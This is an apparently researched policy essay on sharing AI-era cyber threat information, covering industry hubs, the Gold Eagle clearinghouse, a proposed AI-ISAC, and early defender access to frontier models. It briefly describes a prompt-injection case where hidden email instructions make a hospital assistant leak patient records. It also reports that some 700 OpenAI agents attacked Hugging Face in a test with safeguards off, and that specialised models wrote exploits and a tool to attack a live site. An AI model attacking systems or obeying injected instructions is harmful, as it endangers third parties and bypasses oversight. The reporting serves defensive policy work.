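Security companies share threat information more automatically through the Cyber Threat Alliance, the non-profit that Michael Daniel heads. Members exchange it in near real time on a platform called Magellan. Records follow the STIX format, and the Alliance has added a style guide so that members use the same names and labels. According to *Building resilience through collaboration*, the guide has reduced errors and made sharing more efficient.

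In *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (2026), Jeremy Brown of the security company Trinity Cyber says that his company contributes several thousand indicators to the exchange each week and searches for attacks using those from other members. Through a programme called Early Share, members also show one another research before they publish it, which gives analysts time to study a new technique while few people know about it. Brown thinks such context turns an address into a useful lead, and that faster sharing makes the recipient's judgement more important.

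The Alliance can help protect small operators without requiring them to read threat reports. If one member identifies a malicious address and another updates the firewalls it sells to block it, a utility with one of those firewalls is automatically protected from that address. This may be the best practical argument for industry channels, although it helps only operators that can afford a member's products and keep them up to date.

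Any exchange of this kind could attract free riders, companies that take others' information without contributing their own. The Alliance addresses this by requiring every member to connect to the platform and share a minimum amount, according to the ISAO Standards Organization, which supports information-sharing groups. The rule seems to suit security companies, which collect threat data as part of their business. But a rural hospital would have little to contribute, so it has to benefit as a customer of a member company.

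### Shared repair of open-source software

In 2026 companies also began to pool the work of repairing flaws. Volunteers and small teams maintain much of the open-source software that large companies use, and AI has overwhelmed them with flaw reports. In January Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data transfer tool cURL, stopped paying for reports because AI had produced so many bad ones. Since the spring, maintainers have struggled less with bad reports than with the number of real flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Poireault that it used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70. Chainguard, a company that sells secure versions of open-source software, said banks had approached it after their AI models found flaws that the banks weren't equipped to fix.

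Suppose one of those banks finds a serious flaw in a free library that thousands of companies use to read image files. It could now turn to at least three industry hubs.

Chainguard launched Athena on 16 June with more than two dozen members. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats* describes it as a platform for sharing vulnerability information, with tools for fixing what AI models find. The bank would add its flaw to the members' common pool, and the coalition would prepare a fix under embargo, keeping the flaw secret until disclosure. At launch Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and produced 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. Three weeks later Chainguard (2026) reported more than 40,000 findings, 42 percent of them critical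 or high in severity. The launch figures amount to about one patch for every ten findings, which suggests that finding flaws was still much easier than fixing them, though the gap would be smaller if many findings were duplicates.

Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 June, focuses more on the people who maintain the software. A shared response team would check the bank's report, help the library's maintainer prepare a fix and coordinate its disclosure. If the library had no active maintainer, Akrites would repair the latest version itself. Its founders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Each member must lend one to ten engineers and pay a fee, which makes free-riding difficult. In August the project's technical head, Christopher Robinson, said that thousands of reports had already arrived, about 30 percent of them duplicates. He expected to begin taking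 automated reports in September (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*).

Lightwell is a commercial service from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, which announced a $5 billion commitment to open-source security in May. The service launched commercially on 8 July (IBM, 2026). The bank could submit its flaw under embargo and ask for a fix to the version of the library it already runs, which programmers call backporting. The bank would then not have to move to a newer version, which might break other software and take months to test. Red Hat says the service opened with more than 6,500 repaired software packages and sends its fixes back to the original projects for review.

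Having three hubs may recreate some of the confusion they were meant to end. If the bank took its flaw to Athena and a telephone company took the same one to Akrites, the library's maintainer could receive two reports and two incompatible fixes. Chainguard, Cisco and JPMorganChase belong to both hubs, but somebody still has to compare the reports. In August, a contributor to an Openwall security mailing list (2026) warned that Akrites seemed to duplicate work Linux distributions already did on a private list, and could split the community into parallel processes. That same month, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA introduced, announced plans for another exchange, according to Muncaster (2026) in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

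Common software could make the hubs easier to connect. Akrites is building its platform on VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's system for coordinating vulnerability disclosure. CISA uses it too, as the law firm Wiley notes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). But the hubs would still have to agree on who may see an embargoed flaw and who contacts the maintainer.

### Objections

Competitors who meet in private to exchange technical information risk breaking antitrust law and giving away trade secrets. Industry responds by keeping the subject narrow, as the Forum does with its three categories and nine permitted uses. The antitrust exemption in the 2015 sharing law also helps. For anything the law doesn't cover, Wiley's lawyers suggest that companies look for other protection, and note that contracts may govern confidentiality in private initiatives. Contracts can protect trade secrets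 but can't exempt companies from antitrust law. The antitrust risk seems small when developers share jailbreaks, which have little to do with prices or market share. It would be greater if they agreed to delay releasing a model because of its test results.

Critics also doubt that companies will keep sharing when it becomes inconvenient. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which explain how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these on 65 criteria, including whether the company had firmly promised to share particular information with other companies and governments. On that criterion, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent. Amazon scored 75, Google DeepMind 50 and OpenAI 10, because OpenAI's framework mentioned working with government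 and industry without specifying what it would share. Seven of the twelve scored 25 percent or less.

These scores measure written promises, and practice can be better or worse. OpenAI signed the Forum's agreement and had published seven threat reports by mid-2025, so its score of 10 percent understates what it shares. Anthropic replaced its framework while the researchers were writing, so its score of 90 percent may describe commitments that have since changed. Still, a company can more easily abandon a practice it never promised to continue. It can also weaken a promise. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it had changed its framework to say only that it "may" do so.

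Nobody outside the Forum checks what its members withhold. A developer could share a dozen minor jailbreaks and withhold the one that would delay a product launch. The Forum has good reason to keep the contents of the exchange secret, because a public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, and companies might stop contributing if outsiders could read everything. But that doesn't justify hiding how much members share. The Forum could publish how many items each member shared and how long repairs took, or let an independent auditor see the records. The public knows how sharply participation in CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing fell because an inspector general examined the program. The Forum's channel may be working much better, but there are no comparable figures to show it.

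Operators that don't belong to any of these groups pose a harder problem. The founders of Akrites include Citi, JPMorganChase and Vodafone, but no hospital, water utility or power company. Lightwell's embargo service opened only to financial companies, with health care and government to follow. Techzine's *IBM and Red Hat invest $5 billion* reports that customers pay for it by subscription.

Supporters reply that outsiders still benefit, because Akrites and Lightwell send fixes back to the original open-source projects, where anyone can get them for free. Akrites has also promised to help critical infrastructure install patches before attackers strike. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's security chief, says the effort should "measure success in patch deployment, not patch publication". That would be the right measure for small operators if Akrites includes their systems in the count.

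The reply works well for an operator that can install the newest version of its software. A hospital that depends on an old version may need a backported fix, which Lightwell sells. Publishing the fix also alerts attackers to the flaw. By then, a bank that took part in the embargo may already have protected itself, while the hospital is only beginning to test the update. Industry hubs could therefore make open-source software safer for everyone and still widen the resilience gap between banks and hospitals.

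## The case for a government-run clearinghouse

A rural hospital has no engineers to lend to Akrites and may not be able to pay for Lightwell's fixes, but it can reasonably expect help from its government. Supporters of a government-run clearinghouse think only the state has a duty to help operators that can't pay, and that it alone can combine secret intelligence with reports from every sector.

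Secret intelligence could change which flaw engineers fix first. Suppose researchers find one flaw in a popular tool for building websites and another in an obscure program that controls water pumps. The website flaw looks more urgent because far more organisations use the tool. But if an intelligence agency knows that foreign hackers have been collecting manuals for those pumps, the government can move the pump flaw to the top of the list without revealing why. An industry hub might never learn of the danger. In August, Cybersecurity Dive listed using intelligence this way among the most useful things a federal clearinghouse could do. The clearinghouse could also help operators reduce the risk in other ways when a specialised industrial system can't be patched.

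Seeing across all sectors matters most when they share the same flaw. In 2021 hackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool inside many commercial products. Few software makers document the open-source code they use, so operators often couldn't tell whether their software included Log4j. CISA, companies and other groups needed months to find and fix the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. AI may now find several such flaws in a month.

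Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thinks small operators and local governments have the most to gain, because they lack the resources to find and deal with new flaws themselves. He told GovCIO Media & Research that the new clearinghouse could "level the playing field" (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). But the government's duty to these operators is more political than legal, because President Trump's order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A hospital that received no help could not sue for it.

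### Executive Order 14409

Much of the order concerns the government's own computers. In *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave officials 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems, military networks and civilian agencies. CISA had the same 30 days to expand its services and help operators get defensive AI tools. The White House budget office had to look for grant money for developers of AI that detects flaws, and the government's personnel office had to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists. The order also sets up voluntary testing of new models and tells prosecutors to prioritise AI-assisted hacking.

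Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse. It should coordinate scanning so that companies don't all search the same program and leave others unsearched. It should also find flaws and confirm that they are real, then coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches, starting with the most important. AI developers and operators take part voluntarily.

The order provides no money for the work. It makes all of it "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies must pay for it from funds Congress has already given them or gives them later. The only grants the order mentions are for detecting flaws, although repairing them takes longer.

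The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and said the clearinghouse was already taking in and ranking flaws.

### Who runs Gold Eagle

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with contributions from CISA and the Defense Department. It is a surprising choice, since the job involves persuading programmers to fix their code. One reason for the choice is that large banks were among the first companies to use Claude Mythos Preview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke mainly about financial institutions at the launch, and K&L Gates expects banks to be among the first companies the government approaches.

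CISA contributes its existing coordinated disclosure programme. The Defense Department's part is the least clear. The order requires the Treasury to consult the department's National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications and would be an obvious source of secret warnings. The department also sponsors the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helped build the clearinghouse's technology.

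Since 1988, the institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has helped people who find software flaws work with the companies that make the software. It did this by email for most of that time, but in 2020 it switched to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website where the finder, the software's maker and a coordinator can discuss a flaw in private.

The administration did not name the companies taking part in Gold Eagle at launch, although Anthropic had said it would join, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Anthropic had some reason to be wary. A month before the launch, the administration had forced it to take its most advanced models offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A developer that reports a problem to Gold Eagle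 is therefore reporting it to a government that recently shut down a product, which an industry hub has no power to do.

### The path of a report

*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) summarises a CISA fact sheet of 14 August that explains how Gold Eagle and VINCE fit together. Gold Eagle screens large numbers of AI-generated reports, and those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that CISA still wants people to submit traditional reports directly to VINCE. Earlier accounts were less clear and conflicted, with some from July describing VINCE as a new platform or as the place where all reports arrive.

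Suppose a software company's AI model scans open-source code over a weekend and produces 500 reports. One concerns the program that controls water pumps.

The company first has to submit its reports. *Gold Eagle Initiative*, a guide from the law firm McDonald Hopkins, noted in the summer that the public could not yet use Gold Eagle, so the company might need an invitation. An independent researcher with a single finding could go directly to VINCE, which accepts anonymous reports. However, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns that anonymity limits how much the finder can join in discussing the case.

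Gold Eagle then looks for duplicates. If a bank's model found the same pump flaw last week, Gold Eagle should merge the two reports. Analysts already do this by hand for ordinary reports. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how a team at Idaho National Laboratory, which supports CISA, looks for an existing CVE number and checks old cases and publications before opening a new case. The job is harder with AI-generated reports because two models can describe the same mistake in quite different words.

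The next step is validation, which means confirming that the flaw exists and that an attacker could reach it. An engineer might install the pump program on a test machine and send it the command that supposedly makes it fail. This check is needed because a model's analysis of the code may be wrong, or another part of the program may block the command before it does any harm.

The remaining reports need ranking. CISA and CERT/CC share a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which produces a recommended action instead of a score. In CISA's version, analysts ask whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them and how much harm could follow. The answers lead to one of four recommendations, ranging from tracking the flaw to acting on it as soon as possible. The pump flaw would probably rank above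 one that only crashes a photo viewer, even if nobody has exploited either.

The highest-ranked reports go to CERT/CC. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would prepare reports for "potential" coordinated disclosure, so some will presumably never become cases. If the pump flaw becomes one, an analyst brings the company and the program's maintainer together in VINCE to discuss the repair and agree on when to publish it.

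Finally, somebody has to tell the water utilities. A senior White House official told reporters at launch that Gold Eagle's administrators were still creating a way to send information about flaws to the people who need it without leaking it to attackers. ISACs could carry many of the notices. WaterISAC told utilities about the launch within two days, in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). A notice about the pump flaw could take the same route once a patch existed, but each utility would still have to know that it runs the affected program.

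### Volume, staff and money

The White House announced Gold Eagle without saying how many reports it had received, how many people worked on it or what it cost. A month later, most of the public information about it still came from the June order. In Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2026* (2026), published in October, CISA's Chris Butera discussed how the clearinghouse was coordinating the search for flaws. There still seem to be no public totals for any of these figures or for completed patches.

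The administration says it built Gold Eagle with "existing authorities and resources". CISA was already short of staff then, and in October DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, a senior specialist who had helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving for another job.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, wants the government to record a baseline now so people can later judge whether Gold Eagle helped. The government could publish the typical time from report to patch and the share of affected operators that installed the patch, without describing any unpatched flaw. Chainguard has already published totals for Athena, so secrecy is a poor reason for the government to withhold its own.

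### Legal protection for those who report

Companies may hesitate to tell the government about a flaw that has no fix. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief who now works for Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail about how Gold Eagle would protect companies that do. He pointed to SolarWinds, a software company whose breach by hackers was discovered in 2020. The Securities and Exchange Commission later sued the company and its security chief over what they had told investors, but dropped the case in 2025. Barney wants Congress to protect companies from legal consequences when they report their own problems.

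The main protection now is the 2015 sharing law. The senior official at the launch said without the law's renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Even while the law is in force, K&L Gates warns companies not to assume it covers every report. VINCE belongs to a university research centre, so a court might not treat a report sent there as shared with the federal government. Companies could also consider a separate programme, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, which keeps qualifying reports out of public records and limits how regulators can use them.

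The Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research centre, so it must avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private companies. A software maker therefore has less reason to worry that the institute will use the company's secrets to build a rival product. But the institute must also keep its sponsor, the Defense Department, fully informed about its affairs, so a company that wants to limit who learns about a flaw should ask what the department can see.

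Independent researchers depend on a May 2022 Justice Department policy against charging people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a software company from suing a researcher, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors. A later administration could also withdraw it.

### Criticisms of Gold Eagle

Moussouris objects to the Treasury's role because coordination depends on trust. Researchers and software makers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and also know CISA, but the Treasury has no such relationships and no experience of this work. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, adds that Congress gave CISA the job of raising awareness about vulnerabilities. The best reply is that the Treasury doesn't have to contact programmers itself. It can bring in the banks it already knows, while CERT/CC deals with the maintainers.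 That works for daily business, but the Treasury also helps set priorities. If it puts banking software first, the pump flaw may wait, which would fail the operators that most need the clearinghouse.

CERT/CC may not have enough people either. Moussouris says it lacks the money for the analysts a programme of this size needs, and reports could wait for weeks or months. Screening can't replace hiring, even if software first removes most of the bad and duplicate reports, as Gold Eagle's defenders can argue. Real flaws still need human attention, and AI now finds a great many of them. If software discarded 90 percent of a batch as large as Athena's first 40,000 findings, 4,000 would remain. Twenty analysts who each opened two cases a day would need 100 working days, or about five months, to open them all. CERT/CC would not receive all of Athena's findings, and it could start with the worst.

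Many people will never use the clearinghouse. Moussouris points out that researchers around the world will scan whatever they like and report directly to maintainers, so the government can prevent duplicate work only among those who agree to take part. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, likewise doubts that anyone will go to Gold Eagle first. But he sees it as somewhere to take a flaw that needs national coordination, such as the one in Log4j, rather than a bug in a little-used photo viewer. Moussouris also thinks the government could at least stop its own agencies from duplicating each other's scans, which seems realistic because they already answer to the president.

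A large store of unpatched flaws will also attract attackers. Moussouris argues that a hacker has little reason to break into a thousand software projects when one database might hold the flaws in all of them. Keeping reports in separate stores is risky too, because some of the software makers and industry hubs that hold them surely have weak security. A clearinghouse could limit the damage from a break-in by deleting technical details once a flaw is fixed and restricting each case to the people working on it. It could also decline reports that a maintainer can handle alone, which would make the collection less valuable to thieves and suit CERT/CC's limited staff.

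The NSA's involvement is also a problem because the agency uses software flaws to spy on foreign targets, so it can have a reason to want some left unpatched. By late July the administration had not published guidance on the confidentiality of reports. Foreign researchers and companies would find Gold Eagle easier to trust if a clear rule allowed intelligence agencies to add warnings to a case but not to delay its patch.

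Noah Ringler, who led AI policy work at the Department of Homeland Security, questions why the government built a separate clearinghouse instead of giving existing bodies more resources. Stamos wants the government to restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with operators. He also says that "the private sector is doing a great job here", but his call to rebuild CISA suggests that he mainly objects to a new body, not to government involvement. In the administration's defence, Gold Eagle feeds cases into VINCE and does not replace it. The president's order also got the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department working together within six weeks, and Congress rarely provides new money that quickly.

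This criticism seems the hardest to answer. Better screening will help, but analysts, maintainers and operators still have to do the rest of the work, and the order gives them no new money. Congress could keep Gold Eagle open and fix this by paying for more staff at CERT/CC and CISA.

The critics see uses for a federal clearinghouse. Moussouris says there would be "real value if it is executed well" in one that checked reports before they reached maintainers, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected, but she advises the administration not to attempt too much. Lorenc is less interested in the checking, because companies have become much better at separating real flaws from false ones. He thinks the government's important role is to tell people about a flaw and what they can do about it. His company runs Athena, which does some of the same checking, so he has an interest in leaving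 that work to companies. Having the government focus on warnings is still sensible, because a federal warning can reach operators that have never heard of Athena.

States may take on some of the work. In August Governor Gavin Newsom announced a California programme to help find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks across state systems and critical infrastructure. A state can't match the NSA's intelligence, but it is closer to its water utilities and may be able to send help more easily.

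### The proposed AI-ISAC

Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in software. A year before its launch, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a different body for threats that involve AI systems themselves. This AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, would share information about those threats across the critical sectors. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Cyber Director, whereas industry runs most existing ISACs.

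For example, a hospital might discover that its AI scheduling assistant reveals patients' records when someone sends it an email with hidden instructions. VINCE could handle this if the fault lay in one product. But the same attack may work on many assistants, and an AI-ISAC could warn banks and power companies that use them before attackers tried it there.

The plan set no deadline for creating the AI-ISAC. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the Gold Eagle announcement mentions the AI-ISAC, so its future is unclear.

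The plan also leaves membership unclear. It describes sharing across critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of the 16. A narrow reading would limit membership to hospitals, banks and utilities that use AI, while a broader one would also include the companies that develop it.

The main argument for including developers is that the other members can't fix the models themselves. The hospital can switch off its assistant, but only the developer can retrain the model or change its safeguards. The developer may also see the same trick in other customers' traffic and can tell whether an attack is spreading.

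Excluding developers from the AI-ISAC would do more harm than including them, because members would lose the people best able to fix a reported problem. Still, customers may speak more freely when their suppliers aren't listening. A hospital might not want to describe an embarrassing failure in front of a company it is negotiating a contract with. Developers might also use the meetings to sell products, and they already have the Frontier Model Forum for their own exchanges. These concerns seem manageable. The AI-ISAC could let operators talk among themselves first and then send the developer an account without the hospital's name, much as existing ISACs do with warnings about ordinary attacks.

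Some people doubt that AI threats need a separate body. Michael Daniel told CyberScoop that AI-written phishing may turn out to be "still phishing", which defenders could fight much as they do now, or it may differ fundamentally. He thinks policymakers could probably copy some existing channels for AI threats but still have much to learn. If AI-written phishing can be fought in much the same way, a bank should keep sending warnings about it to its current ISAC, and an AI-ISAC should concentrate on attacks such as the one on the hospital's assistant.

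### A federal centre for AI risks and a seventeenth critical sector

A federal centre for AI risk information would have a wider remit than either Gold Eagle or the AI-ISAC. People sometimes call it an AI fusion centre, after the offices that states set up following the attacks of September 2001, where police and federal analysts combine their information. The centre could bring together intelligence reports, developers' accounts of misuse and cyber evaluation results. Its analysts might notice, for instance, that a new model can attack a type of controller that foreign hackers have been studying. The NSA, the developer and the water utilities would each have only part of the information needed to see this.

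The centre would fill a gap, because the 2015 sharing law is poorly suited to evaluation results and Gold Eagle deals with particular flaws. But it would also hold unusually sensitive information, and companies would worry about regulators seeing it. Many federal agencies send operators warnings, so bulletins from a new centre would add to the clutter. It would do more good by giving its findings to CISA and the ISACs, which operators already know.

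Another proposal is to name AI the seventeenth critical sector. Each sector has a lead federal agency that studies its risks and works with its companies, as the Environmental Protection Agency does for water. AI developers would also get a lead agency, and officials would have a clearer duty to help protect the developers' models and data centres from attack. Since 2021 the Secretary of Homeland Security has had to review the list of sectors periodically and can recommend changes to the president.

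Designating AI as a critical sector would do little by itself for the operators that use it. It would not bring new money or security rules, and the government already treats information technology as a critical sector, which covers much of what AI developers do. The designation could also make it unclear which agency is in charge. If an AI system shut down a town's water pumps, the agencies for the water and AI sectors might each expect the other to lead. The government would have to settle this before an attack so the utility would know whom to call.

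## The case for giving defenders early access to the strongest models

A clearinghouse can warn only about flaws that somebody has already found. Supporters of early access want trusted defenders to look for new ones with the strongest AI models before attackers have anything comparable. If the maker of a pump controller finds a flaw in its own code and ships a fix, water utilities can install it before anyone exploits the flaw. Even a fast warning may come too late for some utilities if attackers find the flaw first.

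Early access gives defenders a temporary advantage, because other developers will build similar models. It also reaches only the defenders a developer chooses to trust. The case for early access therefore depends on who those defenders are and how much they can fix before similar models appear.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model would help attackers as much as defenders, and no safeguards were good enough to block only the attackers. Anthropic said the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. For example, it found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a free program that many products use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic gave defenders the model first because it expected other developers to reach this level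 soon, perhaps without taking much care.

Its 11 launch partners were mostly large technology and security companies, such as Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, along with JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access and could search both their own code and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

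### What participants could share

At launch, Anthropic said partners would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able", and promised to publish its own report within 90 days. But the partners' agreements included confidentiality terms. According to Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, the partners had asked for these terms because they were nervous about sharing sensitive findings and becoming targets. Secrecy protects a company with an unpatched flaw, but it can leave other companies unaware that they are exposed to the same flaw.

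In May Anthropic relaxed the terms. Partners may now share findings, tools and code with other companies, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, as long as they follow responsible disclosure. Sharing is still voluntary, so a partner that finds a flaw in software used by hospitals can warn Health-ISAC but doesn't have to.

Anthropic follows a separate timetable for flaws it finds in other people's software, and currently gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for more time, and Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after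 a patch appears before publishing full technical details.

Shorter deadlines put pressure on slow maintainers and let operators learn of a danger sooner. However, some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need more time to design patches. Under the new policy, Anthropic also promises to send reports at a pace maintainers can sustain. It may find it hard to keep both that promise and the 30-day deadline when a project has one volunteer and 20 serious flaws.

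### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Some partners fixed their own software quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. But Anthropic has published only totals and selected examples for its partners, so outsiders can't tell how many of the partners' 10,000 serious flaws now have patches.

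More information is public about Anthropic's own search of open-source software. The May figures below come from Anthropic and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post by Coopersmith (2026) to a security mailing list. The November figures come from Anthropic's current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which includes findings from other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
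|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

People have not yet checked most of the possible flaws. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 (94 percent) as real. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without this review, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

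The number of patches is low even allowing for the 90-day deadline. All 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had passed that deadline by November. Even if all 629 known patches were for these flaws, about 60 percent of them would still have had no known patch. The true unpatched share may be lower, because some reports were probably mistaken and Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

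Critics also doubt some of the numbers. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed list of findings around the start of September. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the list showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severe. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but he used Anthropic's own figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

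Still, the outside firms' reviews suggest that most of the flaws are real, and Garrity himself calls tools like Claude "incredibly valuable" for finding them.

In one case, defenders patched flaws faster with a less powerful model. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, had used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Having people who can change the code therefore seems to matter at least as much as having the strongest model.

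### OpenAI's access programme

OpenAI launched its own programme in February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Anthropic chose the initial partners for Glasswing, while OpenAI let security professionals apply. OpenAI's programme is now part of Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products.

Approved users can get help with requests that the ordinary models refuse. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw, to check that a fix was effective. The ordinary GPT‑5.5 refused. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. That version refused when the user asked to try the exploit on a live website, but the specialised GPT‑5.5‑Cyber built a tool to do it.

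In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and investigating attacks. Daybreak Red adds models trained for riskier work, such as writing exploits to test a company's defences. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the Red model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, while the general model available through Blue completed 2 percent.

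OpenAI verifies applicants' identities and may ask about their organisation, its security skills and the work it plans to do. Users must declare that their work is lawful and authorised. Since September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account much harder to steal. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Organisations that want the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, need separate approval and must connect from network addresses they registered in advance.

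OpenAI keeps monitoring users after it approves them and may temporarily withdraw access to the models if suspicious activity passes a set threshold. But it can't always tell an attacker from a defender. When it announced its Astra model in September, it limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and acknowledged that this would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

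Checking users doesn't stop a model from acting harmfully on its own. During a test in July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to an independent assessment reported by TechInformed. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test and believes they would have prevented the attack. Daybreak users also work with fewer safeguards, so OpenAI advises them to run security work away from the open internet and sensitive systems. A rural hospital may struggle to build a separate network for this, although a large bank can.

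Anthropic has moved closer to OpenAI's approach. In October it opened three tiers of access to vetted security professionals and moved Glasswing members into one of them.

### The August 2026 open letter

The August warning about AI-enabled attacks came in an open letter that more than 100 companies published on the 27th, according to Coker (2026), in *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* sets out what they wanted from four groups:

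- **All organisations** should treat cyber defence as an urgent job for their leaders and fix the most dangerous weaknesses first. Where they can't patch a system without disrupting an essential service, they should protect it in another way.
- **Security and technology companies** should help operators install AI tools and check that fixes work. They should measure progress partly by how many organisations they protect.
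- **Governments** should pay for cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. They should also speed up trusted access for companies that supply critical infrastructure.
- **AI developers** should provide access to their models along with "significant funding", training and practical help.

The signatories recognise that a model alone won't protect a hospital, and they recommend using cheaper models for broad searches and saving the strongest ones for the hardest problems. But their letter contains no deadlines or binding commitments, and many of them sell the products they want others to buy or governments to fund. The request for money and practical help is reasonable, but the companies could have said how much they would contribute.

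### Which operators and countries got in

None of the launch partners Anthropic named in April was a hospital, water utility or power company. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water, health care and communications. It declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Without a full list, nobody outside the company can count how many water utilities are taking part. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

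Rural operators are unlikely to get early access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than a county hospital serves. OpenAI's criteria may have a similar effect, because one of them is whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A security company with thousands of customers can show this more easily than a town's waterworks, which mainly protects itself.

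Supporters can defend giving software suppliers access before operators such as hospitals, because one supplier may protect many operators. If a company that makes hospital software fixes a flaw, every hospital using the software can benefit without needing access to Mythos. Many of the organisations Anthropic added in June maintain software that others rely on, which seems a better use of limited places than giving them to a few hospitals.

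### Do small operators have the staff?

A rural hospital buys most of its software and usually can't inspect or change the code. Even with full access to Mythos, it couldn't fix a flaw in another company's scanner. The model could help it look for weak passwords or exposed machines, but someone would have to authorise the tests, judge the results and make the changes, and many small hospitals and utilities have nobody to do this.

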